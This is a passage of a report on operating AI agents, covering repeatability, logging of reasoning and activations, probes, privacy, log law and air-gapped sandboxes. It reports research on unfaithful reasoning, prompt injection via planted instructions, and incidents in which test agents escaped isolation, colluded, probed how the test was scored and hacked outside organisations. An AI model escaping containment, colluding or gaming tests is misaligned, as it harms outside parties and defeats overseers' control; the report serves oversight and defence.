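If each run of the billing agent has 50 branch points like the one at token 103, and takes the common branch 99.2% of the time at each, about 67% of runs (0.992⁵⁰) will take the common branch every time. Reproducing a failure is harder, because the new run must match one particular earlier run. Two runs agree at a branch point with probability 0.992² + 0.008², or about 0.984, so only about 45% of pairs would agree at all 50. Real branch points vary, and a few with nearly even odds would lower both figures a lot.

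*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) has the most useful measurements for self-hosters. The researchers recorded 60,000 attempts by coding agents at problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. They used three open-weight models and ran two of them on their own machines with vLLM. In ten runs of the benchmark with identical settings at temperature zero, one agent based on the self-hosted Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems.

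Self-hosting did not make the agents noticeably more repeatable. At temperature zero, the standard deviation between runs was 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points for the two self-hosted models and 1.6 to 1.7 points for the third, which the researchers accessed through Mistral's hosted service. Bjarnason and colleagues mention no batch-invariant mode, so the result applies to self-hosters who pin the weights but leave the engine on its ordinary settings. Some of the variation may have come from the agents' tools.

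Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B was fixing a problem in Django, a web framework, and its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. The model then planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem.

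Temperature zero can also make an agent worse. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1.0 but 20.4% at temperature zero. A self-hoster that wants repeatable runs from such a model would do better to keep the higher temperature and fix the seed in a deterministic mode.

Other measurements also found different outcomes when the same agent was run twice. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) ran three models twice on the harder SWE-bench Pro, and only 80% to 88% of tasks had the same outcome both times. *ReFold* (2026) ran seven agent configurations twice on 50 tasks at temperature zero. In six of the seven, the number of solved tasks changed by three or fewer, but more individual tasks changed outcome than these totals suggest. For example, one configuration solved 38 tasks and then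 37, having lost three and gained two. The seventh configuration, which worked closest to the limit of its context window, went from 17 solved tasks to 25.

Results on long tasks across several applications can vary far more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents in business software and resets it to the same state before each run. Three runs of one task scored between 0 and 0.679, so a deployer who ran it only once could have judged the agent useless or fairly good.

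Runs can differ without any of them being worse. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced 6 to 11 versions of the code in each experiment at temperature zero. All were correct and differed only in things like variable names and comments. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to choose similar kinds of action in each run but vary their order. But outcomes were inconsistent for all 15 of their models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which is mildly encouraging for self-hosters with modest hardware, although none of the 15 was an open-weight model.

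Some variation comes from the task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate ordinary desktop software and found that reliability depended partly on how clearly the task was specified. It recommends letting an agent ask the user about anything ambiguous. If the billing agent's instructions do not specify whether to round tax per line or per invoice, a deterministic engine would interpret them the same way each time it processed a given invoice, but that interpretation might be wrong.

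### Replaying a failed run

A repeatable model gives the same output only if it gets the same input, and much of an agent's input comes from its tools. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) points out that web pages change between runs, services return different responses, and websites vary what they show through personalisation and A/B tests. The input also depends on the date. If the billing agent checked an invoice the day before it was due and engineers repeat the task a week later, the agent will see an overdue invoice and may act differently.

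Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested whether agent runs can be reproduced without a model involved. They took the code recorded from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and executed it again unchanged. Only 42 of the 71 replays matched the original run's printed output, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched.

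Most of the mismatches came from logins. AppWorld gives each login token a random expiry time, and 25 replays stopped matching when that time appeared in the output. The database and test results matched in 66 of the original replays, so the effect on the final outcome was small. But a live model would have read the changed text and might have responded differently. In four other replays, the printed output and test results matched but the database contents differed.

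Liu and Lu also found a hidden difference between two replays of one run that ended with identical database contents. When the researchers then requested a password-reset code from each, both printed the same response but stored different data, because their random-number generators had reached different points. Engineers who restart a failed task halfway through therefore need to restore the generator's state as well as the database.

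*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes two ways to repeat a task. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so any difference may come from the agent or the tools. In a controlled replay, engineers supply the recorded results or a frozen copy of the environment. Recorded results only work while the agent makes the same calls as before. If it asks for an invoice it did not open the first time, there is no recorded answer, so engineers have to decide in advance what the replay should do.

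For many purposes, engineers can also replay a run from the model's recorded outputs, without running the model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records each model reply and tool result and can replay a run from these records alone. Its replays were identical in 20 repetitions and made no model calls. Engineers can also replay part of a run from the record and execute the rest with new code to test a fix. On six recorded failures, these tests failed with the faulty code and passed with the corrected code, but the sample is small and the model was simulated. *NovaFabric* (2026) offers a similar mode but does not claim exact replay of hosted models, because they may have changed since the original run.

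Engineers can test changes to an agent's harness on recorded model outputs without running the model again, which weakens the case for self-hosting. If a billing agent paid the same invoice twice, for example, they could add a check for duplicates and run the harness on the recorded outputs to see whether it blocks the second payment. They could do this even if the model came from a provider and no longer exists.

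Recorded outputs cannot show whether a clearer instruction would have prevented an agent's mistake. Testing this requires running the same model on the revised prompt. A provider's customer can do so until the provider retires the snapshot, but will have to repeat the test many times because the replies vary. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) recommends first replaying the unchanged prompt to find out how often the result differs by chance. If the agent behaves differently in 5% of unchanged replays, a new instruction that alters its behaviour in 4% of replays has no demonstrated effect. A self-hoster with a deterministic engine can reduce this chance variation to zero and attribute any change to the instruction.

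Engineers can make up for a lack of determinism by repeating a benchmark many times. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about 9 full runs per agent, and detecting an improvement of one point takes 36.

### What a deployer has to pin

Zhao and colleagues promise identical outputs only when the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model between GPUs all stay the same. *Replayable Financial Agents* adds the prompt, tool definitions, output parser, stopping rule and state of the environment to these conditions.

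| What to pin | How to pin it | What may happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Keep a copy and the hash of every file | A download under the same name brings different files |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Keep copies and hashes of these files too | The same conversation reaches the model as different tokens |
| Inference engine | Keep a container with the exact version and all settings, including the seed | A new version adds numbers in another order |
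| Drivers and GPU libraries | Record and keep the exact versions | The engine runs different routines on the same chip |
| Hardware | Keep the same type and number of GPUs | The chip rounds or groups the additions differently |
| Harness | Keep the code, prompts, tool definitions, output parser and stopping rule under version control | The model receives different text, or the same reply triggers a different action |
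| Environment | Save the starting files and database, tool results, clock times and random-number state | The agent sees a different world and acts on it |

Developers usually distribute the chat template and tokenizer as small files beside the weights, and they can correct either without changing the weights. A deployer that checks only the hash of the weights would miss such a correction.

Hardware is the hardest item to keep for long. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* warns that changing the GPU or software version breaks determinism. If an auditor asks in 2030 about a decision from 2026, a company that has replaced its GPUs can load the same weights but may not get the same output. It would have to keep an old machine or rely on recorded outputs. Security updates cause the same problem sooner because they change the software version. A sensible compromise is to patch the live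 engine promptly and keep the old version on an isolated machine that only replays past runs.

### Limits of a repeatable agent

A repeatable agent also repeats its errors. If the billing agent misreads an invoice because the supplier writes the day before the month, it will misread that invoice on every attempt. A less repeatable agent might read it correctly on some attempts, and the differing results could alert someone to the problem.

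Retrying is also less useful when an agent is deterministic. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench problems on the first attempt with the harness used in its training, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts. With the same prompt, seed and environment, a deterministic agent that failed the first attempt would fail the other four in the same way. The harness should therefore use a new seed for each retry and record it, so engineers can still replay every attempt.

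Repeating an acceptance test on a deterministic agent is pointless, because 300 runs on the same invoice give no more information than one.

Success on one input is weak evidence about similar inputs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved accuracy by a median of 7.5 percentage points. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task in five ways, many models remained sensitive to the wording, although most coped well with failing tools. A deterministic engine always resolves a near-tie between two tokens the same way for the exact same prompt, but a new invoice number or date changes the prompt and may change which token is chosen. The billing agent could therefore handle one invoice correctly 1,000 times and then fail on another that differs only in its date.

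## What complete local logs can show

When the billing agent handles one invoice correctly 1,000 times and then fails on another, engineers need records to find out why. A deployer can keep a harness log of the instructions, tool calls, tool results and human approvals, no matter who hosts the model. Records from the model and its engine include the reasoning text that many models write before they act, the log probabilities, the activations (the numbers a model's layers compute as they process text), and the state of the serving system, such as the engine version and batch size. Only a deployer that runs the model can be sure of getting all the records from the model and its engine.

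Storing every activation would take a lot of space. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, has 28 layers that each pass on 3,584 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a task of 50,000 tokens would fill about 10 gigabytes. A self-hoster can instead store the text and later run it through the same weights to recompute the activations, with small rounding differences. The stored text must be exactly what the model received. Sinha (2026) warns in *Exposure Is Not Commitment* that a pattern found with a reconstructed prompt may come from the reconstruction.

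### What hosted services withhold

The main providers all hide their models' raw reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns it, and Anthropic says this is to prevent misuse. Recent Claude models return an empty field by default, but customers can request a summary written by a different model. Each response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which customers cannot read but must send back with the next tool result. Claude may refuse if asked to repeat its reasoning in the answer. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation told customers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact the sales team.

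OpenAI also keeps its hosted models' reasoning encrypted. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains how to request a summary, though some customers must first verify their organisation. The response includes the number of reasoning tokens, so a customer may learn that its agent wrote 4,000 tokens of reasoning before deleting a file, but cannot read them. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, describes the summaries available for Gemini models as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". Google's *Gemini の思考*, a developer guide in Japanese, warns that a summary can be empty.

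Log probabilities are also scarce. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach returned them, including endpoints for xAI's models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and several open-weight families. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove the log probability settings from any request that uses reasoning, which customers cannot turn off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Providers have a commercial reason to be cautious about returning log probabilities, because researchers have used them to extract proprietary details of a model's design.

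A deployer that uses an open-weight model can often get its reasoning text without self-hosting. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that serve its open-weight gpt-oss models to return the raw reasoning unless a customer opts out. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, collected reasoning text from open-weight models through OpenRouter. A customer of a third-party host could also download the weights and compute approximate activations from the customer's own logs. But the customer could not record the state of the host's engine and would depend on the host to keep returning the reasoning.

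### A deleted directory

Suppose an engineer tells the billing agent to "remove the old test output". The agent should delete `output/2024`, but it deletes `archive/2024`, which holds the company's only copies of paid invoices.

The harness log contains the instruction, the directory listing the agent read, the exact command, the time and the name of anyone who approved it. This may be all investigators need. They might find that the agent asked to delete `output/2024` and a bug in the harness changed the path, or that `output/2024` was a link to the archive, so the agent followed its instruction and the file system was set up badly. Whatever the cause, the log would show that no rule limited deletions to one directory. The company could add that rule without knowing why the agent chose the archive.

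Now suppose the agent asked to delete the archive after reading a README that called everything in it obsolete. The harness log proves that the agent read this sentence, but not that the sentence led to the deletion. In its reasoning text, the agent might not mention the README, and instead conclude that the archive must be the "old" output because it held the oldest files. That would suggest the engineer's wording was the problem.

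Log probabilities could show how close the decision was. At the point in the reasoning where the model first chose a directory, it might have given the archive a probability of 52% and the output directory 46% (log probabilities of −0.65 and −0.78). A rerun could then easily go the other way. If the archive had 99.9%, the agent would probably repeat the mistake. Investigators need the log probabilities of the reasoning itself, because once the archive appears in the reasoning, the path in the final command will have a probability close to 100%, however close the choice was.

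If the logs include activations, investigators could apply a detector trained on earlier runs. It might estimate whether the model's state just before the command resembled its state in runs where it had followed misleading text in a file. The result would make the README explanation more or less likely but wouldn't prove it. Deleting the sentence from the README and replaying the task would test the explanation more directly, without interpreting activations.

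| Question | Harness log | Reasoning text and log probabilities | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent delete, and who approved it? | Full answer | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| Did the harness or the file system redirect the command? | Usually a full answer | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| Had the agent read misleading text? | Full answer if the log includes every tool result | Sometimes a comment on that text | A possible sign of it if tool results are missing |
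| Why did it choose the archive? | Several possible explanations | One stated explanation, which may be incomplete | Weak evidence for or against an explanation |
| Would it choose the archive again? | No answer without reruns | An estimate from the log probabilities | Little more |

### How far to trust reasoning text

Reasoning text often leaves out something that influenced the model. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints, such as a suggested answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The scoring is also uncertain, as three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

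Reasoning text is still much more informative than an agent's final message. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the answers. A deployer that logs only final messages would miss most of them. It is unknown how many a provider's summary would include, so customers should not treat a summary as equivalent to the full text.

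Reasoning text is less complete when the influence comes from a tool result, as it would with the README. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them evidence of a user's preferences, such as emails that revealed the user's politics. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. Among the answers that followed the preference, the researchers measured the share whose reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. For every model, that share was lower when the evidence came from a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B).

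They also calculated how often a preference affects an answer without a record of the decision:

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 30% of those, then 35% of all answers follow it without a record in the reasoning. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help, and it changed the gap between user messages and tool results by at most 7 points. The experiment tested opinions rather than commands, and the researchers wrote the tool calls themselves, so it is only indirect evidence about deleted directories. It is still relevant because a file-handling agent gets most of its information through tools.

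Errors can also arise between the reasoning and the conclusion. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents generally carried out the decisions they stated but often failed to draw the right conclusion from their own reasoning. In the example, the text might correctly describe both directories and then name the wrong one. In the same paper, the measured rate of mismatches between stated decisions and actions varied about tenfold with the method used to extract the decision from the text. Deployers that want to measure this rate should have the agent mark its decision with an explicit tag.

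Even incomplete reasoning text can help find cases to investigate. *Mind the GAP* (2026) searches it for explicit mentions of a risk followed by a forbidden tool call. A self-hoster could run a similar search over every log to find, for example, cases where the agent noted that a directory might hold real invoices and deleted it anyway. Because the search matches a list of phrases, it misses risks that the agent words differently.

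Reasoning text may become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and called for auditing methods that go beyond reading reasoning. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that reasoning text can also become less informative when developers optimise a model against a monitor that reads it. A self-hoster that trains its model further should avoid penalising it for what its reasoning contains, or the model may learn to leave the evidence out.

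### Detectors that read activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Sinha tested whether probes could predict that an agent was about to obey a planted instruction. The agents worked in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides such instructions in simulated emails and other data. For the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, the planted instruction led to an unsafe tool call in 141 runs and failed in 99. Another 40 runs had no planted instruction.

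Sinha scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen unsafe run above a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. Training a probe on all the runs together gave a misleading result, because the probe mostly learned to recognise that an attack was present. It scored 1.0 at separating runs with a planted instruction from clean ones, but only 0.67 at predicting which attacks would succeed.

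Sinha then trained a probe only on attacked runs, so it had to distinguish obeying the instruction from ignoring it. The probe scored 0.853 up to two steps before the unsafe call, and a classifier that used only the visible text scored 0.855. On user tasks absent from their training data, the probe scored 0.795 and the text classifier 0.780. A harness log was therefore about as useful as the activations for predicting unsafe calls.

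Activations were more useful for detecting whether an attack was present (1.0 against 0.908 for text), and they could help when the visible text is missing or has been cleaned. Sinha also tried software that translates activations into sentences, but a classifier that used these sentences to predict which attacks would succeed scored 0.57, barely better than guessing. Investigators should therefore not present such a translation as the reason an agent deleted a directory.

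Other evidence also suggests caution. Sinha cites a study in which a detector was perfect on constructed examples but raised no alarm in any of 342 cases where the model went on to act unsafely. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) built separate probes for 16 kinds of deception. Only 8 of them ranked among the top three probes for the kind they were built to detect. It is still unclear whether these probes would work on agents that use tools.

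Probes take little compute to run, so a company can use them to select runs for more thorough review. A self-hoster would have to train its own probes, and a fairly reliable agent produces few failures to train them on. At a failure rate of 1% and 1,000 tasks a week, the billing agent would need about 14 weeks to produce 141 failures, the number of unsafe runs in Sinha's main experiment. Those failures would also have many different causes. A company could collect examples faster by planting errors in test runs, but the resulting probes might work only on planted errors.

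### Privacy

A deployer that keeps its own logs can investigate a failure without waiting for permission to read them, whereas Anthropic's privacy controls slowed its investigation of the 2025 serving faults. Self-hosting also keeps prompts from being sent to a provider.

Customers can get some of the privacy benefit without self-hosting the model. Vonk reports that zero data retention does not cover Anthropic's hosted Managed Agents service, because Anthropic stores the transcripts. If customers run the server themselves, any zero-retention agreement they have with Anthropic covers the model calls.

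Complete logs also create a risk, because they gather secrets in one place. The billing agent's log would contain customers' bank details, any passwords the agent found in configuration files, and reasoning that repeats them. Someone who stole the log would get all of this without breaking into each system, and employees could read it out of curiosity. The controls that slowed Anthropic's engineers protected its users, and a company that lets every engineer read every transcript removes that protection for its own customers.

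Removing secrets before storage reduces the danger but makes the log less useful. Engineers cannot replay a task exactly, or recompute its activations, if the stored prompt differs from the original. A log with the bank details blacked out might also still leak some of them through its log probabilities, which researchers have used to reconstruct prompts. One compromise is to keep the full log encrypted for a few weeks, accessible only to a few investigators, and to keep a redacted copy for longer. Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach is better still, because then they never enter the log.

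### Review and protection of the log

The complete log would not have saved the invoices in the deleted directory. The harness would have had to block the command before it ran, for example with a rule that allows deletions only inside `output`. Sinha likewise argues that a simple rule easily catches an unsafe tool call once the call is visible. Such a rule works equally well with a hosted model.

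Reading logs can prevent later failures, but reading all of them takes a lot of time. If the billing agent makes 50 tool calls in each of 1,000 weekly tasks, a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each call needs 139 hours a week. Reviewing 50 randomly chosen tasks would take about seven hours, but if ten of the 1,000 had failed, the sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one. The reviewer's time would be better spent searching for risky commands, such as deletions and payments.

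Because failures are rare, most of an automatic detector's alarms can be false even if the detector is fairly accurate. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the ten weekly failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 tasks. It would raise about 58 alarms a week, of which eight would be real. A reviewer could manage that workload, but the company would have to assign one.

Some providers now do part of this work. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, its systems review the actions and hidden reasoning of agents that run on covered models and can send the customer an alert. The customer benefits from a review of reasoning it cannot read, but the alert gives at most a category of concern, and may give no reason at all to customers with zero data retention. The review also happens after the fact, so an agent may already have deleted the directory when the alert arrives. OpenAI warns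 that the alerts are not a complete audit history, and they do not cover requests made through its older Chat Completions interface.

An organization that runs its own model can still monitor its agents poorly. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported finding gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents.

The agent must also be unable to change or delete the log. If the harness and the agent's shell share an account and a disk, the command that deletes the archive could delete the log as well. The harness should therefore send each record to a separate machine before running the command, and the agent should have no credentials for that machine. Its administrators should configure it to accept new records but refuse edits.

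Linking the records with hashes makes tampering easier to detect. Each hash combines the new record with the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

where *r*ₙ is the new record and *H* is the hash function. If someone changes record 40, its hash no longer matches. An agent or intruder with full access could recalculate all the later hashes or cut off the end of the log, so the deployer also needs to store the latest hash somewhere else at regular intervals. Even then, the chain proves only that nobody altered the records after the harness wrote them. It cannot reveal an action that the harness never recorded, such as one by a background program that the agent started earlier.

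### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs that those systems generate automatically, as far as the logs are under the deployers' control. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

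These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. An agent that decides who gets a loan would be high-risk, but a billing agent that only edits invoices and code probably would not.

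The Act requires a high-risk system to record events that help people identify risks and monitor how it operates. It does not specifically require reasoning text, log probabilities or activations, so a lender with a hosted model could probably comply using harness logs. Deployers must keep the automatically recorded logs under their control, so a self-hoster whose system automatically records reasoning text may have to keep that too. A company that builds its own high-risk agent would probably also count as its "provider", the Act's term for a system's developer, and would then have to make sure that the agent can produce the required logs.

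## What an air-gapped sandbox prevents

Isolation limits what an agent can reach, whereas logs help engineers explain an accident afterward. How fully an agent can be isolated depends on who runs the model. But isolation controls only what crosses the sandbox's boundary, so it doesn't prevent accidents inside the sandbox, including some of those that deployers fear most.

### Degrees of isolation

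The coding agent can search the web, download packages and send data to any address if it has open internet access. An allowlist limits it to sites the company has approved, such as its code repository and a package registry. A stricter setup lets it connect only to a provider's model, while its files, tools and logs stay inside the company's network. An air gap removes every outside connection.

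Where the model runs is decisive only for a true air gap, which requires the model, whether open-weight or closed, to run inside the boundary. Anthropic's self-hosted Managed Agents can be limited to a single network connection, but they can't work without it.

Suppliers use "isolation" to mean different things. Mattermost's *Can Agentic AI Work in Air-Gapped Environments?*, from a company that sells messaging software for secure networks, distinguishes an air gap from an "isolated" deployment, which keeps a restricted gateway for outbound traffic. NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Open-Source Runtime for Running AI Assistants* recommends NemoClaw for air-gapped networks because it can use a local model and enforce rules against outbound connections. If the machine still has a route to the internet, such rules are weaker than an air gap because a careless edit or a software flaw could let traffic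 out. A deployer that needs an air gap should remove the route and keep the rules as a second barrier.

Once the hardware is in place, switching an agent to a local model can take one line of configuration. Docker's *Model Configuration* gives an example of an agent with three hosted models listed ahead of a local one. The program picks the first model it finds credentials for, and the local model needs none. If the network has a route out, a forgotten access key would therefore be enough to send the agent's work to a provider. A company that wants every request to stay on its network should list only the local model.

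### Accidents under each design

The table shows what each design prevents if the boundary works as intended. "Damage to outsiders" means damage the agent does directly, such as breaking into another company's server.

| Design | Data leaving | Harmful instructions from the web | Damage to outsiders | Deletion of internal files | Errors in the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet access | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
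| List of permitted addresses | Partly prevented: data can go only to listed sites | Partly prevented: instructions can come only from listed sites | Partly prevented: the agent can reach only listed services | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Single connection to a provider's model | Mostly prevented: only the provider receives data, but it receives everything the model reads | Prevented, if the provider's own web search is off | Prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
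| True air gap | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |

Replacing open access with a single connection to the model improves three of the five columns. The agent can no longer read a stranger's web page or contact a stranger's server, and the company's data can reach only one company under contract instead of anyone with a server. Cutting the connection to the model improves only the data column, by removing that one recipient.

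Suppose the agent reads 20 web pages per task and completes 1,000 tasks a week, and one page in 100,000 contains instructions aimed at agents. With open access, it would read about ten such pages a year. With a single connection, it would read none, so an air gap could not reduce the number.

The protection a list of permitted addresses gives depends on which addresses are on it. If it includes even one public code-hosting site where anyone can open an account, the agent can still read text from strangers and post data where strangers can see it.

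None of the designs blocks instructions in files that the company brings in itself. A supplier's invoice with hidden instructions crosses an air gap as soon as someone copies it into the billing system. An agent that obeyed them could not send data to the attacker, but it could still redirect the next payment to the supplier.

Deletions and coding errors are as likely behind an air gap as outside it. The documentation for the research agent URSA on PyPI, a public store of Python software, warns that running its commands could damage code, data or the computer, or transmit local data. An air gap can prevent only the last of these. *Multi-Agent Orchestration for High-Throughput Materials Screening on a Leadership-Class System* (2026) reports a success rate of 84% for agents using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to screen materials on a supercomputer. Disconnecting them would not have raised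 that rate. The remedies for such failures are backups, file permissions and tests, which work just as well with a hosted model.

*Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a WIRED report that a contractor connected a sensitive system to a personal Claude Code account for two months. The network has heavy security but connects to the internet, so it is not air-gapped. WIRED's sources said the agent had administrative access and appeared to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations "to be without merit".

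If the report is right, allowing the agent to contact only its model would have stopped the passwords from reaching that website. Anthropic would still have received any password the agent read. An air gap would have prevented both disclosures, but the contractor could not then have used Claude Code there.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI failed to contain its own agents, even though it had more control over them than any self-hoster could have. It trained the models, held their weights, ran the servers and sandboxes, and could read the agents' raw reasoning.

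The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". It allowed network access only to an internal service for installing software packages. The agents nevertheless reached the internet through that service and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

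OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. METR focused on 7 to 13 July and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though it says these agents are often unreliable. The counts are therefore approximate, but the attempt to isolate the agents clearly failed.

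OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents also gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand. One of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), one of the report's main findings is that OpenAI did not know about the attack.

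OpenAI had an automated system for monitoring its agents' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the version it was using in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favourable, because by August OpenAI had learned from the incident. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. Both findings support the view that deployers gain more from managing the harness and reading the logs than from holding the weights.

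The incident is weak evidence about how often an ordinary agent would break out, because OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test that rewarded hacking, and many of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended. The billing agent's work doesn't involve attacking anything. But the incident does show that full control over a model doesn't guarantee containment, and OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable abilities soon.

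It also complicates the comparison in the table, because the agents escaped through the only service they were allowed to use. A service that fetches packages from the internet is riskier than a connection that only returns a model's text, but the safety of either depends on the software at the other end. The agents could not have reached Hugging Face without a route out. They could still have attacked OpenAI's research cluster, which was on the same side of the boundary.

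A second example is the three incidents Anthropic found when it reviewed its own hacking tests after OpenAI's disclosure. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported that the test environments should have been sealed off and that the earliest incident dated from April. The review began on 23 July, so Anthropic had missed that incident for about three months. Anthropic ran the tests on dedicated machines with no access to customer data or its own sensitive systems, which protected Anthropic but not the three outside organisations.

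### When the last connection matters

Classified work is the clearest case for a true air gap. A weapons laboratory can't accept even one outside recipient of its data, because a provider could suffer a break-in even if its contract forbids it to keep or misuse the data. Removing the connection to the model may therefore matter more than all the earlier restrictions. The same may be true for an organisation that tests how well its models can hack, because its agents are looking for flaws in whatever connection remains.

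Public accounts of air-gapped agents give little detail, partly because the sites that need them are secretive. The best-documented installation is at Los Alamos, although it is closer to a chatbot than an agent. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* describes how OpenAI staff arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, a closed reasoning model. They installed it on Venado, a supercomputer that is not connected to the internet. Scientists at Los Alamos and two other nuclear laboratories use it from their desktop computers much as other people use ChatGPT.

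Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says that Venado's national security work includes studying how plutonium ages and developing guardrails against biological threats. The agency that oversees the laboratories also wants AI to help analyse diagnostic data and design experiments. The installation is good evidence that a strong closed model can run behind an air gap. But a person doing this work can check the model's answer before acting on it, so the installation provides little evidence of how an agent with a shell would behave there.

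The laboratory has also built URSA, the agent whose documentation warns of damaged files. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Meet URSA* (2026) describes it as a team of specialised agents that propose hypotheses, plan experiments, run simulations and analyse the results. In fusion research, it reduces the number of expensive runs by choosing which designs to simulate. The laboratory wants to make URSA better at handling errors, such as misread data and failed exchanges with outside tools, before using it where mistakes would be serious. The laboratory does not say that URSA runs on the classified network, and an example in the documentation connects it to OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.

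Other organisations are preparing similar systems. *Generative AI for FFRDCs* (2025), a paper on federally funded US research centres, uses the open-source toolkit OnPrem.LLM to analyse sensitive documents with open-weight models that can run on disconnected networks. An Agentic AI Foundation article compares several agent programs for industrial sites and rates the open-source Goose best suited to air-gapped use.

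Even with a true air gap, someone has to bring in data, software and new weights. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that air-gapped nuclear weapons systems are "not immune to cyberattacks". Carrying everything in by hand does let staff inspect each item first.

### What isolation costs

An air-gapped agent cannot search the web, send email or download packages. URSA includes an agent that collects information from web pages, and that agent would have nothing to read. If the coding agent needs a newer version of a library to pass its failing test, it has to wait until someone brings that version into the sandbox. Agents that book travel, answer customers by email or follow the news cannot do their jobs at all.

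The company can restore some of these functions by keeping copies inside the boundary. Coder, which sells development environments, describes an air-gapped design with an internal code repository, a local store of software images and a copy of the editor extension catalogue. Staff download each update elsewhere and carry it in on secure storage media, and they have to fill the package store the same way. If the store fetches missing packages from the internet on request, the network again has the kind of connection that failed at OpenAI.

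An air gap delays security patches as well as model updates. According to Precision Federal, a consultancy that designs air-gapped systems, its clients choose a model, engine and hardware once and then keep them for months (*On-prem LLM deployment for air-gapped federal environments*, 2026). Los Alamos announced o3 on Venado on 28 August 2025, three weeks after the date on OpenAI's GPT-5 snapshot, so its scientists were already a generation behind.

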